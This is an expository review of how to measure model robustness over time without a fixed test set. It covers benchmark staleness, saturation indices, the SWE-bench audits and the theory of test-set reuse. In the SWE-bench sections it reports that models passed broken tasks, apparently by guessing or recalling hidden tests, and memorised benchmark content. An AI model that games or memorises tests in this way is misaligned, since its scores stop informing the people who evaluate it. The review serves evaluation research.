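# Evaluating model robustness over time without relying on one fixed dataset

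## What it means to test robustness without one fixed dataset

Researchers usually judge a machine-learning model by running it on a benchmark, which is a set of test items with a scoring rule and a procedure for running models on them. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a physical mark used as a reference point for measuring elevations (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a dataset and a metric count as a benchmark once a community of researchers has adopted them as a shared framework for comparing methods. A surveyor's mark is useful because it stays in place. Researchers have tended to treat test sets as fixed reference points too, which causes much of the trouble with measuring robustness over time.

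Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when inputs differ from those used to build it. Definitions vary, and *Transparency Distortion Robustness for SOTA Image Segmentation Tasks* (2024) criticizes the literature for lacking a coherent one. Most definitions require naming the change. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), for instance, describes robustness as reliable performance under specified changes in the input. A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete unless it says which changes the model is robust to.

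A model's robustness can be tested against natural change, corruption, rewording and attack. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives an example of natural change, in which a network that learned from clean, sunny-day images may struggle in the rain. Corruption includes the noise that a damaged sensor adds to a picture. Rewording and attack are easiest to see in text, and *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit for testing language systems, illustrates both with film reviews. Replacing words with synonyms is a rewording, and it should not change whether a model classifies a review as favourable or unfavourable. Adding the string "aaaabbbb" to the end of a review because it makes the model misclassify is an attack.

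Many of these failures come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Goel and colleagues describe a model that identifies the names of people and organisations in news articles. New names keep appearing, so the model goes out of date, and a test on articles from the training period overestimates how well it will do on next year's articles.

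Rewording a question can have a large effect on a model's score, though it seems the mildest of these changes. *The Wording Effect* (2026) rephrased the questions of three benchmarks and tested eight language models on them. A model gets credit for a question under the strict count only if it solves every phrasing, and under the lenient count if it solves any of them. Phi-4, a Microsoft model from December 2024, has a reported score of 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. It scored 38.2% on the strict count and 99.2% on the lenient count. Some of that gap comes from the method, since adding phrasings can lower the strict score but never raise it, and a model that made random errors would also show a wide gap. Still, the reported score comes from a single phrasing and is near the top of the range.

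### How a fixed set goes stale

A benchmark is stale when it no longer measures what it was built to measure. This can happen in five ways.

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data contains test items or close variants of them. In *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a test that asks for a Python function to check whether a number is prime, when the training data already contains the same request word for word. They also count it as contamination if the test only adds an introductory sentence before the request, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute this.

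*Adaptive overfitting* occurs when repeatedly choosing models by their score on one test set produces gains that do not carry over to new data. For example, a laboratory might try two hundred settings on a public test, publish the best, and then find that the gain disappears on new questions. This can happen without leaked test data or cheating. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) call benchmarks "stateful" because every new attempt builds on published scores and borrowed settings from earlier ones. How often this does real damage has to be measured, and the studies they cite found less of it than theory allows.

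A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models score near the maximum and their scores are too close to distinguish statistically. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2021, the top systems now get nearly identical scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) computes an index of saturation from leaderboard scores. The paper distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models also have similar scores but may still be far below the maximum.

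*Faulty items* are the most obvious cause. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that the documentation for the German Credit data, a set of bank records that researchers have used since 1994, mixes up the codes of eight variables. For example, it lists the code for living rent-free as the code for renting. Such errors don't grow as a dataset ages, but they matter more once models' scores are close. Dehghani and colleagues cite an audit that found wrong labels on 6% of the validation images in ImageNet, the standard image-recognition set. That error rate hardly matters when models differ by twenty points, but it can decide the ranking when they differ by one.

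Finally, a fixed answer key goes out of date as *the world changes*. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *When Benchmarks Age*. The key for SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark, still lists China as the world's most populated country, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. The researchers checked the time-sensitive questions in five factual benchmarks against the web in July 2025 and found that 24% to 64% of the answers were out of date, depending on the benchmark. Their search was right about 90% of the time on a hand-checked sample, so the true shares may differ somewhat.

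These causes need different fixes, so writing new questions isn't always the right one. New questions of the same difficulty help against contamination but not saturation. An outdated answer key needs new answers, but the old questions can stay. Fixing adaptive overfitting requires questions that nobody has yet tuned a model on, which stops being true as soon as a public leaderboard starts using them.

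### What stays fixed when the items change

Chen and colleagues give a formal definition of the alternative. They write a static benchmark as D = (X, Y, S), where X is the set of prompts, Y the expected answers and S the scoring function. A dynamic benchmark is a pair (D, T), where T is a transformation that modifies the dataset. At time t the model faces

Dₜ = Tₜ(D), for t = 1, 2, …, N,

and N may be infinite. Suppose D holds one problem, in which Anna has 3 apples and buys 4 more, and T redraws the numbers and recomputes the sum. Then D₁ might ask about 5 and 9, with the answer 14, and D₂ about 12 and 6, with the answer 18. The definition also allows D to be empty, in which case T makes the items from scratch, for example by collecting last month's competition problems.

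The definition puts almost no limits on T, so it doesn't guarantee that D₁ and D₂ are equally hard or even measure the same ability. Other accounts specify more of what should stay constant. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) fixes the metric and lets the dataset, the task and other parts vary. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) bases comparability on the benchmark's objective. Neither is enough for a comparison across years, because two tests can have the same metric, such as accuracy, and the same objective even though one is much harder.

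Researchers commonly sort dynamic benchmarks by what changes. *DeepFact* (2026) distinguishes between test sets that grow in response to models' weaknesses, changes in the state of the world, and new prompts from real users. For comparing periods, it is more useful to sort benchmarks by what stays the same. The table lists six things that can stay the same. One of them depends on a model's training cutoff, the date after which no material is known to have entered its training data.

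| What stays fixed | What changes | Data the method still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A collection procedure | The items, which researchers gather again by the same steps | The same kind of source, and people to label what comes from it |
| A date rule | The items, all first published after the training cutoff | A steady supply of dated material with known answers |
| A generating program | The items, new on every run | Templates or rules, and a way to compute the answers |
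| An attacker's budget | The attacks, which fit each system | Starting inputs, and a rule for what counts as success |
| A mathematical bound | The models or inputs under the bound | A sample from which to compute it |
| A common scale | Both the items and the models | Some items or models that appear in more than one version |

A budget might be a hundred attempts per target. A bound might guarantee that altering a given input by less than a stated amount cannot change the model's answer.

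"Dataset-independent" can mean independent of any one list of test items, but every method depends on some data. *LivingArena* (2026), for example, has no fixed pool of questions. Language models write new questions for one another during a tournament, each using the target's earlier results to probe for weaknesses. The method still depends on data indirectly, because the questions a model can come up with depend on what it learned in training.

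### Three demands that conflict

A method for testing robustness over time without one fixed dataset must meet three requirements. Its test items must be fresh, meaning they reflect the current world and still challenge current models. The items must not overlap with the models' training data. Scores from different periods must be comparable.

Freshness and lack of overlap with training data are different properties. A sum with newly drawn numbers may be absent from every training set but have nothing to do with this year's world. A problem from last week's mathematics competition is new by date, but Chen and colleagues warn that competitions reuse problems, so a model may already have been trained on it.

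Comparability is the hardest of the three to keep, and it can be lost even when nobody means to change the test. Iris, a small table of flower measurements, is one of the most widely used datasets in the field. After years of use, people discovered that several versions were in circulation, differing in a few entries. One lists the ninetieth flower's petal length as 5, while the original lists it as 4. Longjohn and colleagues note that published results on Iris are therefore not necessarily comparable. A benchmark that replaces its items on purpose has this problem on a much larger scale.

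If a model scores 80% on last year's items and its successor scores 70% on this year's, the scores alone don't show whether robustness has fallen. The successor is better if the older model would have scored 60% on the new items, and worse if it would have scored 80% again. Last year's items may also have leaked into the older model's training data and inflated its score. The gap could also be due to chance. With 100 items in each test, ten points is about 1.6 standard errors, which is within the range of luck; with 1,000 items it is more than five. But a larger sample only settles that the two scores differ. We can tell whether the items are harder or the model is weaker only if the two tests have something in common.

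Robustness concerns how well performance holds up under a stated change, so even a proven drop in accuracy would not be a drop in robustness. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) therefore requires robustness comparisons to use the same declared set of conditions or, if the sets differ, to analyse how they relate.

The choice of questions can greatly change a model's measured robustness. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave language models questions about news events together with a passage that supported a false answer, and counted how often the models adopted it. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 42.7% of the questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, and on 92.0% of those about events from November 2024 to April 2026. The later events fell after its training cutoff, so it rarely had its own answer to weigh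 against the passage. A maintainer who had replaced the old questions with the new ones between two rounds of testing would have recorded a large drop in robustness even though the model had not changed. Lai and Huang recommend rerunning a fixed group of questions, testing a new group alongside it and reporting the two separately, because replacing questions changes both the period covered and the difficulty.

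Whether new items are as hard as the old ones depends on which models are used to measure difficulty. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, was designed to produce scores between 46.9% and 74.6% among a pool of models frozen on 24 August 2026. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on its public board scored above that range, the best at 91.6%, and the paper estimates that the calibration lasts about six weeks. Resetting the range for each new generation of models would keep the test difficult, but scores would stay around the same level whatever the models could do, so comparing them across years would not show whether models had improved.

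Chen and colleagues propose to check difficulty by choosing a measure of item complexity, Ψ, and calculating how much it varies from one version of the test to the next, Var(Ψ(Dₜ)). If it varies a lot, nobody can tell whether a lower score reflects less contamination or harder items. When they rated 22 dynamic benchmarks on this criterion, four of the five that rely on a date rule offered no support for it, while all seven that generate items by rule offered at least some. This is roughly what one would expect, since a program can hold the number of reasoning steps constant, while a maintainer who collects last month's problems can't control how complex they are. The weak point is Ψ, because most existing measures of complexity work in only one domain.

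The remaining way to connect two versions is to keep an anchor, an item or a model that appears in both. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) suggest combining stable anchors with refreshed items that stay hidden until use. The demands conflict for anchor items, because an item must be old to link versions, but the longer it has been in use, the more chances it has had to leak into training data. Keeping it secret slows the leak but prevents outsiders from checking it. Anchor models avoid this problem, but somebody has to keep them running unchanged, and companies withdraw old models.

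Researchers have documented how existing benchmarks aged, derived mathematical results on reusing a test set, tried to rebuild old test sets from scratch, and run experiments on overlap with training data. Others have tested robustness with dated tests, generated tests, adaptive attacks, and measures that need no labelled answers. Still others have worked on linking scores across versions or followed long-running series whose tests changed.

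## Records of ageing benchmarks

Leaderboards, the public tables of models' scores on a benchmark, provide the most direct evidence of how benchmarks age because they show when the best models' scores start to bunch together. This saturation matters for robustness as well as for ranking. Akhtar and colleagues cite a parallel study in which small changes to the experimental set-up affected scores much less once a benchmark had saturated. The models may have become more robust by then, but a score near the maximum also has little room to move, so a saturated benchmark can make almost any strong model look robust.

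The simplest way to decide whether a benchmark is saturated is to set a threshold score. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a study of reasoning tests, sets it at 80% accuracy. At least one family of models had passed that threshold on 27 of the 52 benchmarks, including nearly all of those from before 2025. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how far apart the scores are. It would count a benchmark as saturated if the top five models scored 82, 86, 90, 94 and 98, even though those scores separate the models well, and it would not count one on which all five scored 79.

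### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues ask instead whether the best models' scores differ by more than chance. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Google and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, consisted only of text, and had public documentation, clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. A search of highly cited papers added two more, and further searches added types that were missing, such as multilingual tests. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's top five scores, release date, size, answer format, known faults and other properties, and a second person reviewed every record.

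The five-report rule favours benchmarks that developers still find worth reporting. A benchmark that saturated and fell out of use before 2022 would usually be missing, so the sample may understate how often benchmarks saturate.

The index uses the scores of the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, s₁ and s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly how far the gap would typically move if the benchmark had used a different sample of questions:

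SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

S equals 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows. In the paper, values of at least 0.7 count as high saturation and values of at least 0.9 as very high.

A textbook formula would set m to the number of test items, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would have such small standard errors that they would almost never count as saturated. The choice makes a big difference. Suppose the first model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on a test of 400 items.

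| | m = √n = 20 | m = n = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 7.5 points | 1.7 points |
| R | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| S | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| The paper's label | Very high saturation | Low saturation |

The same two scores on the same test get opposite labels. S is therefore not a probability, and its level depends on a convention that doesn't follow from sampling theory. The same problem occurs with real benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The paper reports an S of 0.92 for this benchmark, but using the full n would give about 0.14.

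When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin, out of five, but the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore much more reliable than any count of saturated benchmarks. Because a larger m always lowers S, using the full n can only lower that count or leave it unchanged.

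The labels also don't match an ordinary significance test. R is 1.19 in the right-hand column, but under the paper's 95% criterion, two models count as different only if R is above 1.96. The benchmark would therefore get the label "low saturation" even though its first and fifth models are statistically tied.

The index also doesn't account for which questions each model missed. In the example, the first model got 380 right and the fifth got 372. If the fifth missed the same 20 questions as the first and eight more, a standard paired test would show a difference that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two models missed entirely different questions, the same test would show no significant difference. Leaderboards usually publish only totals, so readers can't tell which case applies.

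The formula also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation well below the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling as the best score so far, so the leading model is always at the ceiling, however low its score. LiveBench, which its maintainers regularly update with new questions, has leading scores of about 79% but an S of 0.99, which falls in the "very high saturation" bin, even though Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe it as stagnation. Under the 80% rule, LiveBench would fall about one point short of saturation.

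Chance moves middling scores more than extreme ones, so the formula even gives middling scores a slightly higher S for the same gap, which is the wrong direction. On 400 items, a two-point gap gives an S of 0.98 when the scores are 52% and 50%, but 0.93 when they are 95% and 93%.

### Age, size and secrecy

With the square root of n, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those older than 60 months. That trend is not statistically significant by itself.

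It is also much weaker than the pattern in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, where nearly every benchmark from before 2025 had passed the score threshold. The two results are compatible because the best score on a benchmark tends to rise as new models come out, so old benchmarks eventually pass a fixed threshold, while the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models can be narrow even in a benchmark's first year. Akhtar and colleagues also measured each benchmark only once, so they compared old benchmarks with new ones and did not follow any of them over time.

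They then fitted a regression with all the recorded properties together. Age and test set size were the most consistent predictors. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. The result for size is partly arithmetic, because the formula for S includes the number of items, so adding items lowers S even when the models and their scores stay the same. Larger tests do also separate models better, but this was already known from statistics. The regression accounts for about 88% of the variation in S across these 60 benchmarks, but with nine kinds of predictor, that figure is a poor guide to how well it would predict S for a new benchmark.

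Several other patterns weakened when the researchers considered age. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the association was no longer significant after adjusting for age. Expert-written benchmarks looked less saturated than others of a similar age, though the researchers consider this only suggestive.

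The most practically important finding is that private test sets showed no detectable benefit. Akhtar and colleagues say that this rejects their hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, a simple count could not have detected a benefit at the usual 5% threshold. If 29 of 60 benchmarks are highly saturated, four picked at random will all avoid high saturation about 6.5% of the time. The paper compares the values of S, which is a more sensitive test, but with only four private benchmarks, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

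The result also concerns saturation, not contamination. Keeping questions secret is meant to keep them out of training data, but it can't stop five good models from each scoring 95% without having seen the questions. A private benchmark may saturate as fast as a public one and still have given more accurate scores before it did.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recommends more secrecy. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, rates how well a benchmark's design protects users from wrong conclusions, and one of its five dimensions is longevity. Reviewers check each benchmark for 57 ways it can fail. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1, and safeguards reduce one or both. For example, the risk that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a test of how language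 models respond to hazardous requests, restricts such runs. The reviewers judge that this cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk (severity times likelihood) falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns no points for this risk. BenchRisk adds up the points and converts them to a scale from 0 to 100.

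Most of the 26 benchmarks scored very low on longevity. MLCommons, an industry consortium, gives the median as 5 out of 100, though the median of the published, rounded scores is 5.5. AILuminate scored highest, at 75, followed by a private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, at 52. MLCommons runs AILuminate, and one of BenchRisk's authors also worked on it. MLCommons expects AILuminate to degrade too and is building a system to renew its prompts.

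These scores are expert judgements about safeguards, not measurements of how long benchmarks lasted. When five of the authors separately scored one benchmark, their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with actual progress on seven benchmarks. Model performance improved least on the private ARC-AGI test between 2019 and mid-2024, as the test's high longevity score would suggest, but they consider seven benchmarks far too few for a conclusion. BenchRisk can't confirm that secrecy prolongs a benchmark's life, because it awards points for secrecy on that assumption.

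Whether ARC-AGI counts as saturated also depends on the definition. McGregor and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the original challenge had "recently met its end", while Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI as unsaturated in 2026. Both can be right if the best models had solved most of the puzzles but the fifth-best was still well behind.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

Someone has to read a benchmark's questions to judge their quality, because leaderboards contain no information about it. In 2026, OpenAI read the questions in two widely used programming benchmarks for this purpose.

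SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a real bug report and the code from before the repair, and must fix the bug. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the tasks, with three experts per task, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* called them "verified to be non-problematic".

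OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) withdrew that assurance. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over implementation details. One test, for instance, imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description didn't request. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.

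The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, and the other 362 may well have a lower rate of such faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as a share of the whole benchmark, which would mean nearly 300 faulty tasks. The known faults affect 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, which is still enough to matter for the top scores. If a model could pass none of those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, close to the best published score of 80.9%.

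The second cause was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized task content. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the effect on scores remains unknown.

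Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors don't cancel, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass a narrow test that a model working only from the description fails. Near the top of the leaderboard, most of the remaining tasks were faulty, so a higher score could reflect better memory more than better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. The Decoder noted that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. However, the audit includes evidence against OpenAI's own model, and anyone can check the published examples of faulty tests.

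OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from the company Scale AI, as a replacement. It had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. Other organisations also took up the test. For example, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* presents results from the public dashboard of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit.

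OpenAI retracted the recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two.

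These figures imply that models can pass broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed. If the engineers are right that only 482 tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete work, and this was the fault the engineers named most often for about 69 tasks. The model must have passed at least 36 other broken tasks, probably by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests required. The true number of broken tasks may be higher, because the 445 tasks that the filter cleared did not get the same close review.

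SWE-Bench Pro contained bad tasks from the start. When the best model scored 23%, most failures were probably genuine, but at 80%, bad tasks may account for a large share of the remaining failures.

Gains on SWE-bench Verified had slowed before the audit, with the best result rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the last six months. The same slowdown would have appeared if models had reached the limit of their ability, so OpenAI had to examine individual tasks to find out that the tests were partly responsible. In the survey of 60 benchmarks, the 40 with documented faults were more saturated than the 20 without, but they were also nearly 21 months older on average. Models may have exploited the faults, or researchers may have had longer to find them. Repeated scores can establish roughly when a benchmark stopped separating the best models, but they can't distinguish between these explanations.

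## Theory of reusing a test set

Adaptive overfitting can inflate scores even on a benchmark with no faulty items or leaked answers, and statisticians have worked out how large the effect can get.

A test set is trustworthy the first time because the developers chose their model without knowing anything about those particular items. As far as the model is concerned, the items are a random sample, so the ordinary laws of sampling apply. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the model's score on n items will differ from its true accuracy by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). If developers fix k models before anyone looks at the test set, the probabilities add up. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the result:

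Pr(at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n), which is of order √(log k / n). With n = 10,000, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. The margin grows slowly with the number of models, as long as nobody uses the scores to choose the next model.

### What happens when scores guide the next model

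Once developers do use the scores, their models are no longer independent of the test items, and the bound above doesn't apply. Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker knows nothing about the subject and never sees an answer:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored 50% or better.
3. Submit a final list that gives, for each question, the majority answer among the lists kept.

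Each of those lists did slightly better than chance on these questions, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. The final list scores above 50% by an amount of order √(k/n), although it would do no better than chance on new questions. For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, √(k/n) is 0.32. The constant factor for this attack is a little over 0.2, so the score is inflated by about seven points.

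| Random lists submitted (n = 10,000) | Margin for models fixed in advance | Typical best score among the random lists | Approximate score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 51.3% | 52.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 51.6% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 51.9% | 71% |

Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so the attack needs only one adaptive step. Real developers don't submit random answers, but Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the attack resembles the common practice of combining the models that did best on the test.

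### Thresholdout

One remedy is to reveal less about the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the test set (the "holdout"). The developer can use the training set freely. The maintainer chooses a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B, and the algorithm then handles each query as follows:

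1. It computes the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added, draws new noise for the threshold and reduces B by one.
4. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose T is three points. A developer whose model scores 86% in training and 85% on the holdout usually gets back 86%, which reveals almost nothing new. If the model scores 99% in training and 85% on the holdout, the reply might be 85.3%. The developer learns that the model has overfitted the training set, but the noise hides the influence of any single test item. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical condition under which changing one item barely changes the probability of any answer.

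The number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of test items, n, provided that the number of failed checks grows more slowly than n². But the constants are large. To keep 1,000 answers within ten points of the truth with 95% confidence, while allowing ten failed checks, the theorem as stated requires about 17 million test items. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter parameters are possible, but the theorem is more useful for showing how these quantities scale than for designing a test of 10,000 items. Any estimate of the model's accuracy can replace the training score, such as one from the developer's own private questions.

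### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, where people mainly need to know the best score so far. The maintainer chooses a margin η. The algorithm computes each submission's error on the test set. If that error is lower than the published best by more than η, the algorithm publishes the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it publishes the old best again. For example, suppose η is one percentage point and the best published error is 20%. A submission with an error of 19.4% changes nothing, but one with an error of 18.7% lowers the published figure to 19%. The next improvement must get below 18%.

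This works because errors lie between 0 and 1, so the published figure can improve only about 1/η times. Every other reply repeats a number the developer already had. This leaves few enough possible histories that Blum and Hardt can apply the bound for fixed models to every model that could come up in any of them. The resulting error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it barely grows with the number of submissions. However, for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, the theorem guarantees accuracy only to within 15 to 20 points, while competing models often differ by only one point.

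The Ladder does much better in practice than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets the margin automatically from the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They ran the random-answer attack against it with 4,000 hidden labels. The score was inflated no more than expected from picking the best of k random lists, whereas the ordinary leaderboard of Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, gave a strongly inflated score. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed.

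Developers can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts if the maintainer runs it separately for each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

A more serious weakness appears when a benchmark has several criteria. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) lets users weight the criteria as they like, so many models can each be the best under some weighting. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set must grow with √k, which is as fast as if the maintainer had to report every submission's score accurately. For a million submissions, ignoring constants, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000.

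They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks, using programs that send each question to one of two models at random. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's task scores if no earlier submission had beaten it on every task. In the other, the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record. The 90th percentile of the gap between scores on reused and held-out questions averaged 8.4 points in the first version and 4.1 in the second. The attacker came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones in 95% of trials in the first version and 49% in the second. These attacks took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. The first version is relevant to robustness because robustness benchmarks also usually report separate scores, in their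 case for clean, corrupted, reworded and attacked inputs.

### Kaggle competitions and the worst case

Actual overfitting has been much smaller than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see during the contest, and a private part, whose scores it reveals at the end. Competitors can adapt only to the public part, so the gap between the two scores estimates adaptive overfitting. Because the split is random, differences between the data in the two parts can't normally explain the gap.

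In a competition on recognising spoken words, competitors made 24,263 submissions against 3,171 public items. Here √(k/n) is 2.8, or 280 percentage points, so the worst-case formula sets no limit. Yet the top tenth of submissions tended to do slightly better on the private part than on the public one. In a competition on insurance purchases, the top submissions' public scores were too high, but only by about a point. Across the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was mostly within two points in either direction. Five had larger gaps, and each had a non-random split or a very small test set (one public part had 90 items).

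Roelofs and colleagues did find traces of overfitting. In most of the four largest accuracy competitions, the gaps were bigger than chance would produce. The evidence against chance was strongest among the top submissions and weakest among each team's first submission, as you would expect from adaptive overfitting. But the test treats submissions as independent, which they aren't, and with 200,000 items even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

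They also question whether limiting the reuse of a test set helps. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle restricted how often people could submit, as Blum and Hardt describe. The 24,263 submissions also came from many teams, and each team saw detailed feedback only on its own submissions. Researchers who rebuilt the ImageNet test set reached a similar conclusion without Kaggle's rules. Scores fell on the new images, but newer models kept most of their lead.

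### Explanations for the mild overfitting

Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, asks why benchmarking has worked even though researchers ignored the statistical advice against reusing test sets. One answer is that researchers are in effect running the Ladder if they react only when a new model clearly beats the best one. Allouah and Duchi's result weakens this explanation for benchmarks with many criteria, where many more submissions count as an improvement in some respect.

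Mania and colleagues give a different reason, that models make similar mistakes. Among 66 ImageNet models compared in pairs, two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Similar models tend to be right by chance on the same images, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a fluke. By the standard calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to score about 257,000 fixed models to within one percentage point. Accounting for similarity roughly quadruples that number.

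A factor of four is modest, however, because the margin depends only on the logarithm of k. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can help much more when developers choose models adaptively, but the condition is hard to check because it covers every model the developers might have submitted. They expect that several explanations work together, including that tests with many answer categories are harder to overfit, for which other researchers have found evidence.

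Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a third explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe briefly. If a short message determines the final model, there can be no more models than possible messages, so the bound for fixed models applies with k equal to the number of possible messages. They had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude develop models for eight datasets, using scores from a validation set. Another agent summarised each method in a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fresh agent rebuilt the model from only the prompt and the training data. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals. In one language-modelling run, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply at 8.

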